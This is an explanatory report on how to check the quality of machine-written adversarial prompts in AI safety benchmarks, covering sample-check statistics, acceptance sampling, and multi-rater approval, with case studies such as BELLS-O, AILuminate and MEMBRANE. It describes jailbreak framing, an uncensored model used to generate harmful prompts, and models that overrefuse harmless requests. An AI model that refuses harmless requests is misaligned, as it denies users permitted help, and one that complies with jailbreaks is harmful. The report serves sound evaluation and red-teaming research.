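# Checking the Quality of Synthetic Adversarial Benchmark Prompts: Sample Checks and Multi-Rater Human Approval

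## Synthetic adversarial prompts and how defective ones distort a safety score

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts and a rule for scoring the responses. Developers and outside researchers use one to estimate how often a language model gives help it should withhold. An adversarial benchmark consists mainly of adversarial prompts, requests written to draw harmful output from a model. Some ask plainly, while others use a jailbreak, which is wording or framing meant to get a model past its safety training, such as a claim that the request is for a novel.

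Many benchmarks report the compliance rate, the share of prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. Others count only unsafe compliance, meaning responses that give usable harmful content. Because human review is slow, benchmarks often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels prompts or responses.

Both figures depend on the prompts meeting the benchmark's own specification. A prompt that fails it is defective, for example because it is harmless, incoherent or in the wrong category. The defect rate, *e*, is the share of defective prompts in the benchmark. It matters more now because many benchmarks contain synthetic prompts, which a language model or another program wrote or reworded, often from an original called a seed prompt.

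People have to inspect this output, and they do so in two main ways. In a sample check, people (usually the authors) inspect a subset of the prompts to estimate the defect rate of the whole set. In multi-rater approval, several people judge every prompt independently, and an approval rule sets how many favourable votes a prompt needs, such as a majority or all of them. Organisers can test the raters by mixing in gold items, which are prompts with a known correct rating. Where a model has reworded a seed, the inspectors must also check intent preservation, meaning whether the new version still asks for the same harmful thing. A new version can preserve the intent and still differ from its seed in difficulty, which is how often models fail on a prompt. On a safety benchmark, a model fails when it complies unsafely.

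### Why language models now write the prompts

Small benchmarks give imprecise scores. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report that jailbreak datasets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. They calculate that if a model complies with 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true compliance rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Halving the width of that interval takes 600 prompts, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Writing the extra 450 by hand is a large job for a small team, but a language model can draft them in minutes.

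*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 and found the same link between size and method. Datasets of up to 1,000 entries tended to be narrow and written by their authors; the smallest held 40 prompts. Those with 100,000 entries or more typically came from templates or language models. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of machine-written prompts or multiple-choice questions. Other teams used a model to extend human-written material, and in one case a small expert-written set of cyberattack instructions grew to 1,000 prompts. Because the counts stop at the end of 2024, they may well understate the present share of machine-written datasets.

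The practice extends beyond safety benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that 31.2% generated at least some of their items with language models and 47.5% used synthetic examples to enlarge their sets.

Leaks are another reason to generate prompts synthetically. Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in the training data of later models, and a model may then refuse the familiar wording but comply with the same request in other words. Reuse makes this worse. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 drew wholly or partly on older ones. A machine can easily reword an exposed seed prompt into one that no model has seen in that exact form.

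### One production pipeline: BELLS-O

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, describe how they made their synthetic prompts in enough detail to follow each step. Their benchmark tests supervision systems, which are filters that flag harmful requests to a chat model or harmful responses from it, but the steps would be much the same for a benchmark that tests chat models themselves.

The input dataset holds 1,400 prompts: 300 benign ones and 100 in each of 11 harm categories. In a standard category the authors wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30. Two categories lean harder on generation. "Harm to Minors" has 70 synthetic prompts, largely because the authors declined on ethical grounds to write any by hand, and "Integrity & Quality", which covers things like plagiarism and spam, has 40. That makes 380 synthetic prompts in all. A standard category went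 through these steps:

1. The authors' hand-written prompts served as seeds. A planning model, Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition, sorted them into subtypes, wrote five examples of its own and drafted the instructions for the next step. It is an "uncensored" model, one that follows harmful instructions where an ordinary chat model would tend to refuse or tone them down.
2. The same model generated prompts in batches of 15. From the second batch on, its instructions included every earlier prompt as an idea not to repeat. Four batches gave 60 candidates.
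3. The authors removed exact duplicates.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, cut the pool to 40. Its task was to reject vague or implausible prompts, to group those that shared an idea under different wording, and to select for variety. The authors chose it because more restrictive models tend to refuse to rank openly harmful text.
5. People confirmed 30 of the 40 by hand.

Half of the candidates survived, but the discard rate cannot be used to estimate the generator's defect rate. The quota was 30, and many discarded prompts may have been sound but not needed. When the automatic filter returned fewer than 40 prompts, a script topped up the list with prompts the filter had not selected, so quality control depended heavily on the human check.

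Another model then paraphrased all 380 prompts. In an early run, a small filter from the company Mistral had detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than its rivals, and the generator was itself a modified Mistral model. Waibl and colleagues suspected that the filter was picking up the generator's style. After the paraphrasing, its detection rate fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed materially. The three-point drop amounts to about 33 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, or nearly 9% of the 380 paraphrased prompts, and a human reviewer might have found nothing wrong with any of those 33.

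Two authors approved every input prompt and reviewed their disagreements together. The paper does not state whether they did this before or after the paraphrasing, which matters because a paraphrase can introduce a defect that no one then checks. For the companion dataset of model responses, one author checked a sample of 200 of the 1,000 harmful prompt-response pairs, 20 from each category. The paper lists as a limitation that the authors did this work themselves, without independent raters or a measure of agreement.

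Other pipelines repair weak prompts instead of discarding them. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) describes one in which a language model writes ten prompts for each harm label, spread across two languages and three difficulty levels. A second model grades each prompt as high quality, acceptable or poor, and rewrites the poor ones. This wastes less output, but the rewritten prompts are also synthetic and need to be checked just as the originals did.

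### Ways in which a prompt can be defective

Suppose a benchmark has a category for fraud and petty deception, and its specification requires a clear, realistic request for help with such an act. The examples in this table are invented.

| Defect | Example | Likely effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No harmful intent | "How do shops spot a forged banknote?" | Models answer, as they should, and a compliance rate counts this against them |
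| Softened by the generating model | The seed asks for a fake sick note; the synthetic version reads "How do I ask my boss for a day off?" | The same, although the seed was valid |
| Incoherent | "Write the refund which the shoes never bought of the shop." | Models guess or ask what the user means, and the result depends on how the judge labels that |
| Wrong category | "Write a cruel joke about my neighbour's accent." | The total may be right, but the figures for fraud and for hate speech are both off |
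| Near-duplicate | "Write a fake sick note for my boss" and "Draft a false sick note for my manager" | One idea counts twice, and the benchmark is effectively smaller than it looks |
| Unrealistic | "Help me sell forged tickets for a concert on the Moon." | The response reveals little about real misuse |

Several steps in BELLS-O guard against particular defects. The uncensored generator makes softened prompts less likely, and the running list of earlier prompts helps prevent near-duplicates. Borderline cases, however, can only be settled by the benchmark's specification. Beyer and colleagues give the example of questions about drug-related conduct that is illegal only in some jurisdictions, which appear even in the widely used AdvBench dataset. Whether such a prompt is defective depends on the benchmark's stated scope. Beyer and colleagues recommend that jailbreak datasets include only content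 that most or all model developers consider harmful, so that no model loses points for behaviour its developer chose to allow.

### What a few defects do to the score

Harmless prompts do the most damage, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Take a benchmark of *N* prompts with defect rate *e*, and assume that all the defective prompts are harmless. Then (1 − *e*)*N* prompts are valid and *eN* are not. Let *h* be a model's compliance rate on the valid prompts, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure, and *b* its compliance rate on the harmless ones. The model answers (1 − *e*)*Nh* + *eNb* prompts. If the benchmark counts every answer as a failure, dividing by *N* gives the reported rate:

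*R* = (1 − *e*)*h* + *eb*

If 4% of the prompts are harmless and models answer 95% of those, a model that complies with 5% of the valid prompts scores 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 95% = 8.6%. A model that complies with 1% of the valid prompts scores 4.8%, and about four fifths of that comes from the harmless prompts. The last column of the table shows the result if the benchmark counts only harmful responses.

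| True rate *h* | Reported, if any answer is a failure | Share due to defects | Reported, if only harmful responses count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 23.0% | 17% | 19.2% |
| 5% | 8.6% | 44% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 3.8% | 100% | 0% |

The overstatement is *R* − *h* = *e*(*b* − *h*), which is between three and four points in every row. This hardly matters for a model that complies with a fifth of all harmful requests, but it matters a great deal for a well-defended one. In this example, the defects account for most of the score once *h* falls below about 4%. They also make differences between models look smaller. The model with *h* = 5% complies five times as often as the one with *h* = 1%, yet its reported rate is only 1.8 times as high. A defect rate that is tolerable when models frequently fail therefore becomes a serious flaw as they improve.

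Adding more prompts of the same quality reduces sampling error but not the distortion from defective prompts. With 150 prompts, a reported rate of 8.6% has a sampling error of about ±4.5 points at the 95% level, enough to hide the distortion. With 5,000 prompts, the sampling error drops to about ±0.8 points, but the distortion stays at 3.6 points.

The example also assumed that *b* is the same for all models, but it can vary. Some models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which is called overrefusal. Suppose that model A complies with 1% of the valid prompts and 99% of the harmless ones, while model B complies with 2% and 60%. With *e* at 4%, A scores 4.9% and B scores 4.3%. B appears safer because of its overrefusal, even though it complies with twice as many harmful requests.

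The formula offers one way to test a benchmark from its published results. Both terms are at least zero, so *eb* cannot exceed *R*. In the example, no model could score below 3.8% unless it refused some of the harmless prompts. If a model that readily answers harmless questions scores 0.5%, the benchmark contains very few harmless prompts. This test cannot rule out near-duplicates or prompts in the wrong category, because a safe model refuses those too.

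Defective prompts also distort benchmarks of filters, but in the opposite direction, because a filter that correctly lets a harmless prompt through is scored as having missed a harmful one. The leading filter on the BELLS-O input set detected 94.9% of the harmful prompts and missed 5.1%. If 2% of those prompts had been harmless and the filter had passed them all, they would make up nearly two fifths of its misses. Two authors approved every prompt, which makes a 2% defect rate less likely, but the example shows that a small share of defective prompts can account for much of a top filter's measured error.

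Scoring the harmfulness of the response reverses the direction of the error. A harmless prompt normally gets a harmless answer, which adds nothing to the count of harmful responses, but the prompt still counts in the denominator. The benchmark then reports about (1 − *e*)*h*, where *h* is now the rate of unsafe compliance on valid prompts. At *e* = 4%, a true rate of 5% is reported as 4.8%. Every model's rate shrinks by the same proportion, so the rankings and the ratios between models don't change. The formula is approximate because the judge can make mistakes. If it labelled one in twenty answers to harmless prompts as harmful, that would add roughly 0.2 percentage points in this example.

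This makes the harmfulness rule much safer to use when some prompts are likely to be defective. However, its error always makes the model look safer than it is. If 30% of the prompts were harmless, a true failure rate of 5% would appear as 3.5%, and nothing in the score would look odd. The rule is also harder to apply because the judge must understand the response. A crude check for refusal phrases at the start of a response avoids this, but it counts harmless answers as failures and can miss a harmful answer that opens with a warning. *SoK* (2025), a review of 272 papers on prompt security, lists the judging rule among the factors that researchers must separate before they can explain a reported attack success rate.

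### What reviews of safety benchmarks have found

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of pass/fail outcomes, such as refused or answered. The review defines safety broadly, including fairness and privacy, so its percentages do not describe jailbreak benchmarks alone. Its case study is AIR 2024, a benchmark built on government regulations and company policies. Language models wrote most of the prompts in AIR 2024, with human review, and its main metric is the refusal rate. Harmless prompts in a benchmark of this design would shift the score in the direction shown by the first formula.

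Yu and colleagues also found that 89% of the benchmarks use fixed data. Fixed data makes results comparable over time, but a defective prompt in the set will affect every later score until somebody removes it.

A prompt is defective if it departs from its benchmark's specification, but many benchmarks are loosely specified. Only 38% of the 210 benchmarks ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, and 34% state which risks they leave out. In the wider sample of Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of benchmarks define what they measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested, including some of "harmlessness". When a definition is contested, two careful people can disagree about a prompt without either having made a mistake.

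Few benchmark authors quantify their uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledge it in some form, typically in a disclaimer. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks in their sample use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a proper confidence interval would cover only sampling error, not the additional distortion from defective prompts.

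Researchers often run only part of a benchmark. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with little or no record of how the researchers chose them. The defect rate of the full set may not hold for such a subset. If 4% of a large benchmark is defective, a random draw of 50 prompts has a 13% chance of containing no defects and a 5% chance of containing at least five, or 10% of the subset. The defect rate of a hand-picked subset could differ even more from that of the full set. Beyer and colleagues accept that academic groups often cannot afford full runs, and they ask for small, predefined subsets that everyone can share.

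Broader audits also found problems with benchmarks, though they bear less directly on prompts. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) identified 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and scored 26 popular benchmarks against them. All 26 carried significant risk on at least one of five dimensions, one of which was correctness. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the code of 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% of the repositories ran without modification, which makes it harder for outsiders to rerun an evaluation after removing suspect prompts.

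Evidence on the validation of synthetic material itself is sparse. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) audited eight representative works on generated text and found none that reported validity with dedicated, reproducible metrics; most relied on later benchmark results or general human judgements. The sample is small, and the survey covers generated data in general. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark authors to verify the quality and relevance of all items, especially in large or automatically generated sets. In their checklist, Yu and colleagues likewise tell authors to state where their prompts came from and to report validation if the prompts are synthetic, but they did not count how many of the 210 benchmarks in their review do so. For AIR 2024, they cite high agreement between people and the LLM judge (0.86, where 1 is perfect), but that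 figure measures agreement on labelling responses, not the defect rate among the prompts.

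## Checking a sample of prompts

Checking a sample takes little work, and a properly drawn sample has a known margin of error, but that margin is wide. If all 100 prompts in a random sample are good, the 95% confidence limit still allows for about 3% of the full set to be bad, or 30 prompts in every thousand.

### How to run the check

The team first writes down what counts as a defect, which can take some thought. *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes how Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group that builds datasets on online harms, collected 2,000 Hindi prompts for MLCommons, the nonprofit behind the safety benchmark AILuminate. One category covered sex-related crimes. Marital rape is not an offence in India, so a strictly legal definition would have made every prompt about it defective. Tattle instead told its contributors to include any act they believed is, or should be,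 a crime there.

The team then draws prompts at random from the finished benchmark, after any paraphrasing. The first 100 prompts in the file would be a poor sample because neighbouring prompts often come from the same batch or template. Picking out prompts that look doubtful may well find more defects per hour, but it cannot give a defect rate, because nobody knows how the chosen prompts differ from the rest. The same limit applies to version 1.0 of AILuminate, which people reviewed as needed, using their own judgement about where a human should look (MLCommons, 2026). MLCommons now plans to track the share of prompts in each category that qualified reviewers have validated.

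Inspectors answer the same written questions about every sampled prompt, without seeing how models responded. If they saw the responses, they might look hardest at the prompts that models answered. Suppose a model complies with 50 of 1,000 prompts, and inspectors recheck only those 50 and discard 20 as not really harmful. The compliance rate falls from 5% to 3.1%. Some of the 20 may deserve removal, but nobody has checked the 950 refused prompts for similar defects.

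After checking the sample, the team accepts the batch, repairs it or generates a new one. If a sample of 100 prompts has three defects, the full benchmark of 5,000 probably has about 150, and fixing only those three leaves about 147 in place. To repair the rest, the team needs to fix the cause, such as a badly worded template, or have someone read the remaining prompts. If the team generates a new batch, it needs to check a new sample.

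### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share *e* of the prompts is defective and the team draws *n* at random. Each one is sound with probability 1 − *e*, so the chance of finding no defects at all is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *e* at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For all but the smallest samples, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The formula does not include the size of the benchmark, so a clean sample of 100 supports the same bound for 5,000 prompts as for 200,000. Benchmark size only matters when the sample is a large fraction of the benchmark.

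The last column of the table applies each bound to the earlier example of a benchmark that counts every answer as a failure. In that example, the model complies with 1% of the valid prompts and 95% of the defective ones, all of which are harmless.

| Prompts inspected, no defects found | 95% upper bound on *e* | Possible overstatement of the 1% rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 17% | 16 points |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5.5 points |
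| 100 | 3.0% | 2.8 points |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.9 points |
| 598 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1 points |

Even if a check of 100 prompts finds no defects, a model with a true rate of 1% could still score 3.8% because of undetected defects. Lowering the upper bound on the defect rate to 0.5% takes about 600 clean prompts, and even then the possible error is half the rate the benchmark is meant to measure.

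Some benchmarks now set targets well below 1%. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reserves its top grade for systems with no more than 0.1% violating responses. It counts only harmful responses as violations. A benchmark that used the same threshold but counted every answer as a failure would need a sample of about 3,000 prompts with no faulty ones before its possible error fell to 0.1%.

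Most samples contain at least one defect. Two defects in 100 give a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 7.0%, calculated with the exact binomial method. The usual textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.7% to 4.7%. Its lower end is impossible and its upper end is too optimistic. With no defects it gives an interval of zero width, as if the team had proved the whole benchmark perfect. (The exact interval divides its 5% risk of error between the two ends, while the bounds in the table put all of it at the top, so the two kinds of figure are not quite comparable.)

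Published error rates for datasets in general usually come from small samples. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of the publications with human annotation reported an error rate. Of 80 such rates, 64 came from a subset of the data, and the median sample size was 200 items. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. One team inspected 300 items and reported an error rate of around 6.7%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 10%. The survey concluded that almost all the confidence intervals were too wide for the reported rate to be reliable.

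### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Often the team only needs to decide whether to use the batch, not to know its defect rate. Manufacturers have long used a method called acceptance sampling for this kind of decision. A buyer inspects *n* parts from a shipment and accepts the shipment if no more than *c* are faulty. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) brought the method to dataset checking and credits it to a 1943 work by Dodge. The paper found that acceptance sampling can offer guarantees similar to those of a confidence interval with up to 50% fewer items. It needs fewer because it does not estimate the error rate directly.

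For prompts, a "shipment" is a set made with the same generator, instructions and filter. The chance that a batch with defect rate *e* passes is the chance of drawing *c* or fewer defects:

P(accept) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *e*^*k* (1 − *e*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to *c*

Each of the three plans below stops a batch with 5% defects about 95% of the time. They differ in how often they stop good batches.

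| Plan | Chance of passing if *e* = 1% | If *e* = 2% | If *e* = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect 59, allow no defects | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| Inspect 93, allow 1 | 76% | 44% | 5% |
| Inspect 181, allow 4 | 96% | 70% | 5% |

Accepting a batch only if a sample of 59 prompts has no defects requires little inspection, but it rejects nearly half of all batches with a 1% defect rate. Inspecting three times as many prompts and allowing up to four defects rejects bad batches just as often and accepts almost all the good ones. Inspectors can also stop as soon as they exceed the limit, which saves time on the worst batches.

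The team should set the plan before looking at any prompts and report failed attempts. If the generator's defect rate stays at 5% and the team keeps making new batches until one passes, it has about a 40% chance of getting a pass within ten tries, even though the passing batch is no better than the ones that failed.

### Spreading the sample over categories

An overall defect rate can hide a category with many defects. If a team spreads 100 prompts evenly over 12 categories, each category gets about eight. If 20% of the prompts in one category are defective, the chance that all eight sampled prompts look fine is 0.8^8, or 17%. Even if the team finds nothing wrong in those eight, the upper bound on that category's defect rate is 31%.

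A simple random sample makes this somewhat worse, because the number of prompts per category varies. In a random draw of 100 prompts from 12 equal categories, each category has a 7% chance of getting four or fewer. A stratified sample avoids this by drawing a set number from each category. If those numbers are proportional to category size, the overall bound still holds, because the chance of missing every defect is no higher than in a simple random sample. That chance is lower when the defects are concentrated in a few categories.

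Stratification ensures that a sample covers every category, but eight prompts from a category still give a much less precise estimate than 80 would. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the prompts in each of 12 categories are flawed, a team needs to check 59 prompts per category, or 708 in total, and find no flaws. In BELLS-O, one author checked 20 response pairs per category. Even if all 20 were sound, the upper bound on the flaw rate in each category would be 14%. A team that publishes separate scores for each category therefore needs a much larger sample than one that publishes only a total score.

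Teams can also sample more heavily from the parts of a benchmark they trust least, provided they then weight the results by each part's share of the benchmark. For example, a team might inspect 100 plain prompts and 100 jailbreaks from a benchmark with 9,000 plain prompts and 1,000 jailbreaks, and find one defect among the plain prompts and ten among the jailbreaks. The raw defect rate is 11 in 200, or 5.5%, but plain prompts make up nine tenths of the benchmark, so the correct estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

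Language, source and template can matter as much as category when dividing a benchmark for sampling. Tattle's hate-speech set, for example, combined 359 prompts that experts wrote in full, 223 that the team developed from stereotypes the experts described, and 419 that it produced by filling templates with slurs and other phrases. A flaw in a template affects every prompt made from it, so it helps to read each template before sampling its prompts. Thirty prompts from one template may provide little more information than a single prompt. Ghosh and colleagues required AILuminate's suppliers to hand over their templates whenever the suppliers generated prompts from a seed, which makes this check possible.

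### The spot check on AILuminate

AILuminate version 1.0 has 24,000 English prompts, split equally between a practice set and a confidential official set. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category. Three suppliers each wrote about a third of the prompts. When the prompts arrived, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 of them for realism, and Ghosh and colleagues report that all the suppliers "generally satisfied" the quality checks.

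It is hard to establish how much of this material came from language models. MLCommons calls the 24,000 prompts "human-authored", but the rules allowed suppliers to use language models if they flagged each prompt that a model had written or translated, even in part. Toloka, one of the suppliers, describes a largely synthetic process in *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*. Experts and staff first prepared 200 "golden" prompts as examples for the human experts and the generating model, not as hidden tests for raters. The company then scaled up with synthetic generation.

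Roughly a third of the benchmark is synthetic if Toloka supplied one of the three equal shares and all of its prompts began as machine drafts. The share is higher if the other suppliers also used machine drafts. Toloka reports 12,000 English prompts, which is half of 24,000 rather than a third, perhaps because MLCommons also collected reserve prompts. The flags that suppliers submitted would show the actual synthetic share.

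Before the volunteers checked these prompts, Toloka's experts had compared them with the guidelines, accepted the good ones and improved or rejected the others. MLCommons also reviewed weekly deliveries over the six weeks of the project. The spot check therefore covered prompts that had already passed at least one round of human filtering, which is a good reason to expect few defects, though Toloka does not say in its account how many prompts its experts rejected.

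The spot check supports no upper bound on the share of unrealistic prompts, because "generally satisfied" is not a count. Only a best case can be calculated. If no two volunteers read the same prompt, they covered 450 to 750 prompts, and if every one had passed, the upper bound would be between 0.4% and 0.7%. But the volunteers worked across four languages, because the suppliers had also prepared French, Hindi and Chinese prompts. An even split would leave roughly 110 to 190 prompts in English, or about 9 to 16 in each category, and raise the best-case bound for English to between 1.6% and 2.6%. The question was also narrow, since a realistic prompt can still be harmless or in the wrong category.

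*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) took the text prompts for its jailbreak benchmark from AILuminate's practice set, so any defects that got through are now in a second benchmark. It scores a system by how far its rate of safe responses drops when a jailbreak is added. A harmless prompt normally gets a safe response with or without the jailbreak, so including harmless prompts makes the measured drop smaller. If 3% of the prompts were harmless, a true drop of 20 points would be measured as 19.4, a small error.

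### The checks on MEMBRANE and GuardSet

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller check in more detail in *MEMBRANE*. MEMBRANE is a guard, a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach a model, and its developers wanted to know how often it blocks harmless ones. They had 320 harmful test prompts from the benchmark HarmBench but no harmless counterparts, so a language model wrote one for each. The check therefore had to look for the reverse of the usual defect, a supposedly harmless prompt that was actually harmful. If the guard correctly blocked such a prompt, the test would count the block as a mistake.

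Three of the authors independently rated a sample of 100 of the 320 counterparts, stratified by category, without seeing model verdicts. A majority judged none of the 100 harmful, and no rater saw harm in 97 of them. Under majority voting, the general formula gives an upper bound of 3.0% on the share of harmful counterparts. Because the sample covers nearly a third of the set, an exact calculation for a finite set lowers this to seven counterparts, or 2.2%. Counting a prompt as defective after a single objection triples the bound to 21 counterparts, or 6.6%, because three prompts in the sample drew an objection.

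The raters also answered two further questions. In one, they rated how harmful the counterparts looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the counterparts scored only 1.23. The counterparts were harmless, as intended, but they also looked harmless, which a simple pass-or-fail check would have missed. A guard should therefore easily let them through. For this reason, Choi and colleagues treat their results as evidence about ordinary traffic and use two outside test sets for harmless requests that resemble attacks.

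Because nobody had rated 220 of the 320 counterparts, two LLM judges scored the full set. The better judge agreed with the human verdict on 99% of the human-rated sample. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the human majority had found no harmful prompts, so a judge that labelled everything harmless would have agreed 100% of the time. The sample would need to include prompts known to be harmful to test whether a judge can detect them.

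Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, built a far larger set, GuardSet, which combines more than 55 public datasets into over 208,000 items for training and testing guards. One language model wrote an explanation for each item's label, and another discarded items whose label and explanation did not match. A doctoral student and an undergraduate then each reviewed two batches of 64 items, checking whether the label was correct and whether the explanation matched it. One agreed with all 128 items and the other with 127.

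If the 128 items were a random draw, the first result supports an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of faulty items, and the second a bound of 3.7%. In a set of this size, those bounds allow for up to about 4,800 and 7,600 faulty items. A random draw of 128 would also contain only two or three privacy prompts, which make up 2% of the training data. Huang and colleagues call the validation small-scale. It works reasonably well as a check that nothing went badly wrong, but it could not support a claim that fewer than 1% of the items are faulty.

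| Check | Sample | What the checkers judged | Result | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AILuminate | At most 450–750 prompts in four languages | Realism | "Generally satisfied" | None without a count |
| MEMBRANE | 100 of 320 harmless counterparts | Whether complying would cause harm | 100 passed by majority, 97 unanimously | 2.2% or 6.6% |
| GuardSet | 128 of about 208,000 items | Label and explanation | 128 passed with one checker, 127 with the other | 2.3% or 3.7% |

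### Authors who check their own prompts

The bounds so far assume that inspectors recognise every defect in the sample. If they catch only a share *s* of the defects, a sample of *n* prompts in which they find none gives a bound of about 3/(*ns*). For 100 such prompts, the bound rises from 3.0% to 4.2% at a catch rate of 70%, and to 5.9% at 50%.

Authors probably miss some defects. They want to finish the benchmark, and they know what each prompt was supposed to ask, so they may read that meaning into a vague one. They also wrote the generator's instructions, so any misunderstanding in those instructions, such as about what counts as fraud, will also affect their inspection. Having several authors rate independently, as in MEMBRANE, prevents them from persuading one another but does not remove assumptions they share. All three of MEMBRANE's raters were authors, so their ratings cannot show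 whether outsiders would have objected more often.

There are good reasons to have authors check the prompts themselves. Most of the difficult decisions concern the specification, and the people who wrote it know it best. An outsider who rejects a prompt may have misread the rules. Ghosh and colleagues had a similar problem with the people who labelled responses for AILuminate, and the improvements they list include clearer guidelines and more frequent meetings with the annotators to discuss them. When a borderline prompt exposes a gap in the specification, an author can also fix it immediately and apply the new rule to the whole set. Keeping the work within the team also means that fewer people have to read disturbing material.

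Authors may know their benchmark's specification well, but if it covers a dozen kinds of harm, they are unlikely to be experts in all of them. For AILuminate's suicide and self-harm category, MLCommons brought in psychiatric experts from Stanford to label responses, because an average annotator may miss signs that a specialist would notice. MLCommons also commissioned Hindi prompts from Tattle, partly because the main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture.

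A team can measure its catch rate by having someone who will not take part in the inspection plant known defects in the sample, for example 20 softened or misfiled prompts among 200 real ones. If the authors find 14 of the 20, *s* is about 70%, although 20 planted prompts give only a rough estimate. The planted defects should resemble those the generator really produces, because easy ones, such as garbled sentences, would inflate the estimate. A simpler precaution is to have one outsider inspect part of the same sample. If the outsider objects to prompts that the authors passed, the team learns of possible problems that the same authors might have missed even in a larger sample.

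### Reusing the sample while tuning the generator

Most teams generate prompts in several rounds, reading some of the output and revising the instructions each time. This is sensible, but a sample used to revise the instructions is no longer good evidence about the rest of the prompts. Suppose a team finds six defects in 100 prompts, rewrites the instructions to prevent them, and then inspects new versions of the same 100. Finding no defects shows that the team fixed the problems it had seen. It does not support the 3.0% bound, because the instructions now fit those 100 prompts better than they fit the rest.

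Developers of machine-learning models handle the same problem by keeping their test data separate from their training data, and that works here too. The team can read as many prompts as it likes while it tunes the generator. Once the instructions, the filter and any paraphrasing are final, it draws a fresh sample and inspects it once. If the sample fails and the team changes the generator again, that sample has become part of the tuning data, so the next check needs a new one.

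Small pilot samples are especially likely to mislead. In one study of generated questions, all 16 in the first sample passed, but only 88.7% of a larger sample did. Finding no defects in 16 items is compatible with a defect rate of up to 17%, so the two results are consistent.

### Defects outside the sample

Checking a sample, even a large, fresh and carefully read one, doesn't fix defects in the rest of the benchmark. If a team checks 300 prompts from a set of 5,000 and finds no defects, up to about 50 defective prompts may remain, and the team doesn't know which they are. This may be acceptable for a single overall score, because the team can report the bound next to it. It is less acceptable when users study individual prompts, run small subsets or compare models that each fail on only a handful of prompts, because 50 defective prompts could then determine the result.

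Near-duplicates are very hard to detect by checking a sample. If every prompt in a benchmark of 5,000 had exactly one near-copy, a random sample of 100 would contain, on average, only one matching pair, and an inspector might put that down to chance. To find duplicates, a program has to compare all the prompts with one another. Ghosh and colleagues did something similar for AILuminate when they mapped the prompts by similarity of meaning.

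Most other kinds of defect can be eliminated only by having people read every prompt. Tattle did this with the prompts its experts wrote in the workshops. A member of the project team read each one and recorded whether it fitted the definition of hate speech, which group it targeted and what kind of user it represented. This was manageable with a few hundred prompts, but only one person judged each prompt.

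## Having several people approve every prompt

Multi-rater approval is meant to catch the mistakes that go unnoticed when only one person judges each prompt. If the raters are fairly accurate and make different mistakes, it removes nearly all the defective prompts. It also throws away some good ones, and it does little about defects that most raters overlook.

### How the procedure works

In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to build a set of 669 prompts that ask image generators for things like forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. Language-model agents planned and wrote the candidates, and another agent approved each one, returned it for revision or discarded it. Five people then independently judged each remaining candidate, which needed at least four approvals to be included. They checked whether the prompt had a clear harmful objective, was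 correctly categorized, and was clear and consistent. They did not have to predict whether an image generator would comply.

Recruitment usually starts with a filter on past work. For *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) hired raters through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to label WildGuardTest, a test set for safety filters. Candidates needed at least 200 earlier submissions and a 99% approval rate, and had to agree with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task. For *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. They considered it unethical to make contestants check one another's disturbing entries, so they hired 14 professional raters with safety training instead. They acknowledged that this group was probably much less diverse than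 the contestants.

Raters need written criteria. The WildGuardTest instructions list four kinds of harmful content, plus a catch-all for anything harmful by common sense, and warn that a jailbreak may hide its real request. The raters saw each prompt together with a model's response but were instructed to judge the prompt on its own. Asking a separate question about each type of defect helps, because a single verdict does not show whether a prompt failed for being harmless or for being in the wrong category.

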